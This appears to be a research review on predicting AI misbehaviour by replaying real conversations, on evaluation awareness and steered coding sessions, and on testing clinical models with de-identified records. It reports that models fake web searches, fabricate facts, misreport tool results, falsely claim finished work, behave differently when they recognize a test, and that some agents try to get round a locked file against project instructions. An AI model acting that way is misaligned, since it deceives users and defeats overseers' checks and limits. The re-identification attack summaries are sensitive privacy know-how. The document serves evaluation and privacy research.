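The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replayed conversations gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. Chance can't explain the miss, because 200,000 answers would contain about 70 cases at the live rate and three or four at the forecast rate.

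To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Let F be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations. Let M be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own deployment, and O the rate observed in live use. Then:

F / O = (F / M) × (M / O)

F/M is the conversation error, which arises because people bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. M/O is the environment error. The model and the source of the conversations are the same for M and O, so a consistent difference must come from the way the replay differs from the live product. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast will look perfect if the first error doubles it and the second halves it.

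Without the environment error, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment therefore accounted for at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5) in the 21-fold calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a replay can't restore the web to the state it was in when the user asked.

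The conversation error was probably smaller because most people asked GPT-5.4 for the same sorts of things as GPT-5.2 a few months earlier. This error could grow if a release adds a tool or attracts a new kind of user. Even under a single model, the rates often varied more from week to week than between releases. This is a reason to replay only the most recent conversations, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain some of the variation.

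### Replaying work that uses tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. A replay that gave an unreleased model real tools could cause the harm it was meant to predict, such as deleting files or leaking a password. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' outputs.

They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last stretch of work in each session. The tool simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command and a plausible variation for a similar one. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

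Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by trying to tell the real ending of a session from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the live sessions.

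These results suggest that realistic replay of coding work is feasible, but they come from the easier part of the problem. The team used only sessions for which it had the complete code, and the original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model acts very differently from the original. A newer judge might also detect differences that GPT-5.4 did not.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

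Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, matters because a model that behaves well only in tests will look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would misbehave). Finally, they searched that reasoning for metagaming, which OpenAI defined in a March 2026 post as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario, such as wondering whether a hidden check will catch a shortcut. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test.

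| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
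| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The classifier relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it mistook for tests came from students with assignments or people trying out what the model could do.

GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations here, so the earlier answers were in its own style. In a forecast, the new model reads answers that an older model wrote, and these may look unfamiliar. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how test-like real coding sessions looked. All six rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. When each judge first rewrote up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the ratings. The team therefore recommends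 using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* asked 12 models directly and found that they could distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. However, such a classifier may be detecting an exam-like format from which the model has drawn no conclusion.

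The effect of this recognition on behaviour is less clear. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, Anthropic's program for automated safety tests. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation and another responds to it. The researchers gave the inventing model real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. A judge comparing a test with a real session then mistook the test for the real one in 32.8% of pairs, up from 4.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks about as often as before.

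In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a different method to make Petri tests more realistic. This raised the score for concerning behaviour in three models and lowered it in GPT-5.5. However, the realistic tests also had subtler plots, with fewer blunt orders and less obvious wrongdoing, so the models may have been responding to the plot rather than to a belief that the situation was real.

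### What removing identifiers may do to a replay

Williams and colleagues write that "account-linked identifiers and identifiable information were automatically removed" before any use in their evaluations. They don't report whether the removal process used redaction, placeholders or surrogates, or how many identifiers it missed.

This wording suggests a mismatch that the paper does not discuss. The live model presumably read the user's raw message, because the user was waiting for an answer about real people and dates, but in the replay the model read the version without identifiers. If so, replaying a model's own conversations compares its answers to raw text with its answers to sanitized text, and the environment error includes the effect of sanitizing. This is an inference from the paper's description of the data.

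One more measurement would isolate the effect. Let R be the rate when a model replays its own raw conversations in a secure environment. The environment error then splits again:

M / O = (M / R) × (R / O)

M/R is the effect of sanitizing, and R/O is the effect of everything else, including the software and tools. No published study appears to report R. Without it, a developer who sees a large environment error might spend months improving the software when the names removed by sanitizing caused the error.

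The effect is probably small for behaviours that don't depend on who or what the user mentions. It could be larger where the model needs a name to use a tool. If a user asks about a particular company and the replay contains only a label, a web search will find nothing useful, and the model may then invent an answer or give none. The effect could also be larger for harassment, because a request to insult a named colleague may read differently without the name. Replay underestimated both fabricated facts (127 per 100,000, against 322 in deployment) and harassment (37 against 63), but the difference in software could explain these errors just as well.

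None of the 20 categories covers the disclosure of personal information. Replaying sanitized conversations would be a poor way to measure such disclosure, as would testing on redacted notes.

Placeholders could also signal to the model that a conversation is a test. The similar shares of live and replayed transcripts classed as tests (5.38% and 5.12%) can't settle this, because the classifier presumably processed both kinds with identifiers removed. Still, if placeholders were a strong cue and appeared in most conversations, both shares should have been much higher. The model's own reasoning offers better evidence. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of live answers, presumably written from raw text, and in 0.007% of replayed ones, or roughly 54 and 21 cases in samples of about 300,000. If placeholders had signalled a test, the replayed figure should have been higher. But many conversations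 contain no identifiers, so an effect on the rest could be hard to see in these totals.

No published experiment appears to change only the identifiers and measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. The nearest evidence is one remark in Lim and Neo (2026), *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, in which an AI model invented the later part of real coding sessions. The model Kimi K3 commented that an invented file-version identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A developer could run the missing experiment by taking a few hundred messages that contain names and dates and showing a model each one raw, redacted, with placeholders and with surrogates. Comparing the responses to each message's four versions would show whether the model's suspicion or its answer changed.

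### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether the public WildChat dataset could be used instead. WildChat contains a million de-identified conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote.

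OpenAI's newer models answered about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is useful given that the conversations are two or three years old, but a developer using the forecasts to choose between two versions would still often pick the worse one.

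The forecasts were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including misreported tool results and false claims of finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This ratio can't come from the same calculation as the 2.44 average, because six categories with 37-fold errors would have raised that average above 10 even if every other forecast had been perfect. It is still believable that the forecasts were worse for these categories, because WildChat contains little work with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

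Calculator hacking is one of those six categories, yet GPT-5.1 did it on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in deployment. A short public conversation can therefore trigger peculiar behaviour in a new model even when no earlier model in the conversation behaved that way.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the deceptive and similar categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that hiding the reasoning made errors about three times larger for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

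WildChat can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the ranking from these judgements almost matched the Petri ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll leave open whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

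### How rare a behaviour a replay can find

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of answers, a sample of 100,000 will contain three cases on average. The chance of seeing none is about e⁻³, or 5%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 95%. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate p requires about 3/p answers. Conversely, if 100,000 answers contain no cases, the rate is probably below 0.003%.

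Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes far more than one case. An estimate accurate to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, requires around 100 cases.

| True rate | Answers for a 95% chance of one case | Answers for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
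| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. As in the paired test, many answers from the same user provide less evidence than the same number from different users.

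Williams and colleagues set a stricter requirement for finding new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their search would notice any with at least ten cases. In 700,000 answers, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would produce 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time. This threshold also rounds to 0.003%, but it comes from a different rule and a sample seven times as large. The assumption has had little testing. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the team established this only afterwards, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

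The grading model's mistakes matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose 3 answers in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader flags those 3 along with 10 harmless ones. The measured rate will be 13 in 100,000, and most of the flags will be wrong. Comparing the forecast with live use would not reveal this, because the same grader makes the same mistakes on both, so the two rates can agree closely. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged answers to find the errors.

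### Steering real sessions towards rare failures

Testers can look for rare failures by starting from a real session and steering it into a situation that seldom arises. Lim and Neo did this with 100 public sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They cut each session after one of the agent's turns. DeepSeek V4 Flash then simulated the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test acted as the agent.

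In one scenario, the task required changing a file that was locked. The three models tested tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited this, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never tried, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. These figures show how a model behaves once it meets a locked file, which a random replay might take millions of conversations to reveal. They can't forecast how often models will do this in deployment, because the testers put a locked file in every session and nobody knows how often users' agents meet one.

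The steered sessions remained realistic. When a judge compared sessions with other real ones, it picked the steered sessions as more realistic 42% of the time and the original, unsteered sessions 43% of the time. It picked scenarios that the same program invented from scratch 29% of the time. The first two figures are based on only ten original sessions. The model under test hinted that it might be in a test in 5 of 900 steered sessions and 1 of 100 unsteered ones.

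Keeping a long stretch of the real session seems important. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the first user message from 50 real coding sessions and had an AI model simulate the rest. Even when they used their best single method for adding realism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the re-creation more realistic than the original less than 20% of the time.

Other developers have also begun to use real sessions. According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes audits that begin from selected internal Claude Code sessions. But only OpenAI appears to have published both forecasts of misbehaviour rates and the rates it later observed, so the evidence on how accurate replay is comes from one company's models and graders.

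## Deciding which conditions to match and protecting the people in the data

OpenAI could replay its users' conversations because it already held them. A hospital that buys a model, or a company that builds one from a hospital's records, first has to decide how closely the test data must resemble the input the model will receive in deployment. That depends on what the sanitizer changed, what harm a failure could do, and how much the test would expose the people in the records.

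### Five steps to a decision

1. List what sanitizing changed. Someone with access to both versions should compare about a hundred documents and note, for each kind of detail, whether the sanitizer removed it, replaced it or only tidied its format. Some losses are easy to overlook. The system in *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* picks surrogate addresses at random, so its notes no longer show which patients live far from the hospital.
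2. Name the harmful behaviours that could depend on those details. A model that drafts replies can leak a name, while one that only sorts messages can't. But sorting may depend on a patient's age or on how long a symptom has lasted.
3. Choose a test condition that matches deployment in the details from step 2. Other details can differ. If the deployed system will filter its input, the test input should go through the same filter.
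4. Set the tolerated loss before running the test, as a number of harmful failures. The test set has to contain enough cases to check it. With only 50 emergencies, even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6% (3/50).
5. Check again in use, and repeat the test whenever the model, the sanitizer or the records system changes.

If you find nothing in step 2, a test on sanitized data is usually enough. It is still worth testing a small raw sample, because a model can come to rely on replacement marks in ways nobody thought to list.

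### Five ways to test

| Test | What it can detect | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data inside the institution | The full loss on raw text, including leaks and reactions to real names | Only staff with access can label the data, so samples tend to be small | More people and programs read raw records, but no records leave |
| Live input passed through the training sanitizer | Failures of the sanitizer and the model together | The sanitizer has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use | The model and its logs receive fewer identifiers |
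| Varied surrogates | Dependence on a short list of names or a single format | Low | No new access to raw records |
| Several sanitized versions, compared | Which kinds of detail affect the answer | Low | Low, if the versions stay together in one place |
| Silent run on live data | Faults in the live feed, recent changes and unforeseen kinds of input | Months of work and a connection to live systems | The model reads everybody's raw input, not just a sample |

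Of the five, only a test on raw data inside the institution directly measures the crossed score from the four pairings before the model runs in a live system. The developer can send the model to the hospital and get back only counts.

Passing live input through the training sanitizer changes the deployed system to fit the test. This can work well with consistent placeholders, but it is dangerous with surrogates that alter facts, because a patient whose age is changed from 91 to 34 could get advice meant for a much younger person. Live sanitization may also be less accurate than the sanitization of the training data, because people often correct a sanitizer's mistakes before releasing a dataset, but nobody corrects them in live messages.

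Varied surrogates, such as misspelt names, rare names and dates in many formats, reveal only the weaknesses that the tester thought of. Comparing several sanitized versions of the same text needs less foresight, since any answer that changes between versions must depend on something the sanitizer replaced. Osborne and colleagues report one such comparison, in which software counted mentions of tumour markers in 144 documents. The counts differed between versions in only five documents. In an emergency department note, the software found no markers in the original or in the versions with consistent or random surrogates, but it found two in the version that used the Markov rule.

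Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every version may have lost the same information. Testers should also avoid releasing the versions together. Anyone who compares them can pick out a real name that the sanitizer missed, because it stays the same while the surrogates change.

In a silent run, the deployed model reads live input, but the hospital hides its output from the staff treating the patients. Staff work as before, and reviewers later compare the output with staff decisions and patient outcomes. The Michigan infection model ran this way for a year, which is how its developers learned that the live feed differed from the archive. A silent run can't show how staff will react to the output, since they never see it. The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if the model flags an emergency that staff have missed. Reviewing such alarms within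 the hour protects patients but lets the output affect their care, and waiting a month may be hard to defend.

### The case against testing on raw data

Raw clinical text contains much more than names. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that it can include family circumstances, treatment choices and details of a patient's sex life. Much of it concerns relatives who never consented. Every test on raw text gives more people a reason to read this material and creates copies and logs that can be lost or stolen. If the model runs on another company's computers, the test also sends the text there.

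The objection may be decisive for outsiders. A university group or a small company often has no legal way to obtain the raw records, and other researchers can't check a result based on data they will never see. Raw tests also tend to be small, because few people have both the access and the skill to label the data. A large test on sanitized text can reveal a rare failure that a raw test of 300 messages would miss.

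Patients' views give some support to caution. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* describes a British citizens' jury of 18 people who heard how de-identification works. Seventeen were comfortable or somewhat comfortable with a computer doing it, and all 18 with a person and a computer doing it together. Jurors worried that the result might not be anonymous and that notes might mention other patients. The jury considered research on de-identified text, so its answers don't show whether patients would accept a hospital testing its own software on raw messages.

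Privacy risks are good reasons to keep tests on raw records small, local and limited to staff who already handle those records. They are a weaker argument against running such tests at all, because a hospital that deploys the model will give it raw input anyway. If the model hasn't been tested on that input, patients face the risk of its errors as well as the exposure of their data.

### What sanitized data can still reveal

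The alternative also carries a privacy risk, because even a perfect sanitizer leaves indirect identifiers, such as an occupation, a rare illness and a home state, that together may identify one person.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for 12 anonymization tools. They drew 100 profiles from US census data and had GPT-4.1 write a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting around each. Every text conveyed five indirect identifiers, and the texts that stated these openly also contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number. After a tool cleaned the text, GPT-4.1 tried to guess what was missing. The team counted a person as re-identified if the guesses recovered the direct identifier, or if the correct guesses gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

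In the table, "plain" texts state the details in standard form, and "unusual" texts use slang or odd formats. "Implied" texts contain no direct identifiers and only hint at the indirect ones.

| Tool | Plain | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
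| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did best on the explicit texts partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text, which would make its output a poor test set. Repeatedly rewriting the text cut the rate on plain texts to 2% when the team specified exactly which details to hide, but only to 56% when the method used Presidio's general list.

These rates don't apply to ordinary notes, because Krčo and colleagues chose profiles whose five details would usually single out one American, and the attacker never looked anyone up. The comparison between plain and unusual text is more useful, because real patients' messages are full of odd spellings and formats, and a realistic test set needs to keep them.

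In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove identifiers from 222,949 real notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. They then matched the predictions against a list of patients and picked one match at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common answers.

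The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of a complete list of the hospital's patients and labelled notes to train on, though 1,000 notes were enough to beat chance on every fact. Safe Harbor allows a record to keep two of those facts, sex and year. Jiang and colleagues extend the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That estimate would hold only if attackers had a similar list for every hospital, because a single national list would contain far more matches for each set of guesses. The finding that a diagnosis alone helps to predict a patient's borough is harder to dismiss, since a medical record without the diagnosis isn't useful.

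A trained model can also reveal whose records it was trained on. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a model to assign diagnosis codes to de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They tested whether an attacker who has someone's note could tell from the model's output that the note was in the training set. The attacker's advantage, the share of members correctly flagged minus the share of non-members wrongly flagged, was 0.47, where guessing gives 0. Halving the training set and shortening the notes lowered the advantage to 0.36, but also lowered the model's F1 from 0.71 to 0.64. Synthetic notes that worked about as well as real ones for training carried a similar risk.

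This attack starts from the note itself, so it can reveal that the note was in the training set but can't uncover a stranger's medical history. Membership is sensitive if, say, everyone in the training set had the same stigmatized illness. The 0.47 figure may also make the attack seem more reliable than it is. Suppose the attacker flags 70% of members and 23% of non-members, and 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The attacker will flag 70 members and 2,277 non-members, so only about 3% of those flagged will be members.

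Surrogates hide many of the identifiers that a sanitizer misses, but not all. In Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2020), *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"*, four readers searched 200 documents for real details left among the surrogates. On average, they found 26.8% of the real details, and only 37.2% of the details they picked out were real. Readers from the hospital that wrote the notes found 32% of the real details, and outsiders found 22%. The readers found 23% of the leaked patient names and 45% of the leaked names of organizations.

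Software does better than people at this. Osborne and colleagues describe a "parrot attack", where the attacker imitates the hospital's detector and looks for names that the imitation fails to mark. They estimate that a machine-learning attack could expose about two-thirds of leaks. They also cite a test in which GPT-3 recognized the celebrity in 72.6% of short descriptions. Consistent surrogates cut this to zero, but changing the prompt brought it back up to 69.4%. Celebrities are the easiest people to recognize, but GPT-3 is very weak by current standards.

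Varying the surrogates helps most when the detector is already good. If the detector misses 5% of highly identifying details, the Markov rule still leaves 57.7% of the Alabama documents exposed, compared with 94.2% for consistent surrogates.

All of these attacks are researchers' simulations, and several give the attacker advantages that a real one might not have. They still undermine the assumption that sanitized data are safe to send anywhere. Testing with raw data on a locked hospital computer may expose patients less than letting fifty companies download a sanitized test set.

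### What the rules require

The EU AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*). Developers' data practices must also cover how they prepare the data, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The article doesn't require raw test data, but sanitizing is a form of preparation, so a developer should be ready to explain why a sanitized test set still represents raw input. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's own list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

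A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the rules on sensitive data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them afterwards. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to other AI systems, but does not oblige anyone to use it. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked to keep the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, and the final text keeps it.

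Comparing several sanitized versions could supply part of the required evidence by showing that the bias disappears when names are removed. But Article 4a covers only bias, so a hospital that wants to count missed emergencies in raw messages needs another legal basis.

That basis has to come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and from national law. Under the GDPR, as Krčo and colleagues summarize it, data are anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person from them, directly or indirectly. Pseudonymized data, which someone can link back to a person using information kept elsewhere, remain personal data. The European Data Protection Board took the same view in guidelines issued for consultation in January 2025. The EU's Court of Justice qualified this in September 2025, holding in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data may not be personal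 for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. A hospital that keeps the table linking surrogates to patients must therefore treat its surrogate notes as personal data, but whether they are personal data for an outside developer depends on the facts. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

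A silent run may count as "testing in real-world conditions" under the EU AI Act. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Such a test is exempt from the rules for systems already in service only if it meets the Act's separate conditions for real-world tests, so a European hospital should check whether its run counts as such a test and meets those conditions before it connects the model.

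American law gives hospitals more freedom. Under HIPAA, a hospital can use its own identifiable records to assess and improve the quality of care without asking each patient, and a contractor can do the work under a written agreement. Research normally needs the patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board. HIPAA also allows an intermediate option, the limited data set, which drops names, phone numbers and record numbers but may keep full dates, ages, towns and postal codes. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone. Keeping full dates and ages avoids two of the main losses under Safe Harbor, which matters for a model that depends on intervals or on the ages of very old patients.

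If the software counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates it. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for test data that represent the intended patients and inputs, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. They are recommendations, and they don't mention de-identification, so the developer has to work out how they apply to de-identified data.

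### A worked case: sorting patients' messages

A hypothetical hospital receives 2,000 messages a week from patients, about 40 of them urgent. It wants an assistant to mark the urgent ones so that a nurse can phone those patients within the hour. Staff answer the rest within two working days. An outside company trained the assistant on old messages with surrogates in place of identifying details, and has never seen a raw message.

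The hospital's privacy office compares 100 pairs of messages. The sanitizer replaced names from a list of 5,000 and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed number of days, which preserved the intervals between them. But it wrote every date in one format, so "since tues" became "since 14 May 2024". Staff had also corrected the sanitizer's mistakes by hand.

The assistant writes no text, so it can't leak a name, but it can miss an emergency, and it may do so more often for some patients than for others. How long a symptom has lasted often determines whether a message is urgent, so dates in the test have to be written the way patients write them.

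Before testing, the hospital decides that the 95% confidence interval for the share of urgent messages missed must lie wholly below 5%. Two nurses label ten weeks of messages and find 400 urgent ones. The assistant may therefore miss at most 11, which gives an interval from 1.5% to 4.9%. The hospital then runs the assistant on its own computers, with the same alarm threshold each time.

| Version of the 400 urgent messages | Missed |
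|---|---|
| Surrogates, as in training | 10 |
| Surrogates with more names and five date formats | 17 |
| Placeholders for names only | 11 |
| Placeholders for dates only | 37 |
| Raw, passed through the sanitizer without hand correction | 19 |
| Raw | 32 |

The assistant would have passed the company's own kind of test, which uses surrogates. On raw messages, it misses 8% of the urgent ones, or about 166 a year, instead of the 52 that the surrogate test implies. The paired test leaves little doubt about the difference. The assistant catches 25 messages with surrogates that it misses when they are raw, and only 3 that it catches raw but misses with surrogates. The loss is 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from 3.0 to 8.0.

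The company could have run the first four tests even without raw text. Their results would not have predicted 32 misses, but the jump from 11 to 37 would have shown that dates were the weak point and that the assistant needed a test on raw text before anyone relied on it.

The nurses read the 25 messages. Eighteen contain dates in forms that the sanitizer had removed, such as "since tues" or "3/3". Four contain unusual names, and three show no pattern. The misses are also unevenly spread across patients. Among 80 urgent messages from patients who need an interpreter, the assistant misses 3 when the text contains surrogates and 12 when it is raw.

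The hospital decides not to deploy. It considers running the sanitizer on live messages, but the assistant would still miss 19, which is over the limit, because the uncorrected sanitizer fails to recognize many informal dates. Instead, the hospital gives the company a list of the date formats patients use and how common each one is, without letting any messages leave the building. The company rewrites its surrogates to follow the list and retrains the assistant. The retrained assistant misses 9 of 400 newly labelled urgent messages when the text is raw, including 3 of the 80 from patients who need an interpreter. The total is within the limit, but 80 messages are too few to show that the gap between groups has closed.

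The hospital next runs the assistant silently for 12 weeks. The assistant misses 27 of 470 urgent messages (5.7%). Fourteen of the misses fall on three days when the live feed cut off long messages after 500 characters, a fault that no test on stored messages could have revealed. The hospital repairs the feed and repeats the silent run instead of subtracting those 14 misses. In the next 12 weeks the assistant misses 12 of 480 urgent messages (2.5%, with an interval from 1.4% to 4.3%), and the hospital switches it on.

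The assistant now marks about 1,900 messages a week as routine, and about one of them is urgent. A weekly sample of 100 would catch one only about every 19 weeks, so the hospital asks staff to log any message marked routine that should have been marked urgent. It also checks each week which senders of routine messages came to the emergency department within two days, and reports the misses separately for patients who need an interpreter. If the log shows more than four misses in any four weeks, when about four are expected, nurses reread a month of messages without seeing the assistant's labels. Chance alone will trigger this check fairly often, but the rereading takes a few days, and a patient could die if a real rise in missed emergencies went unnoticed.
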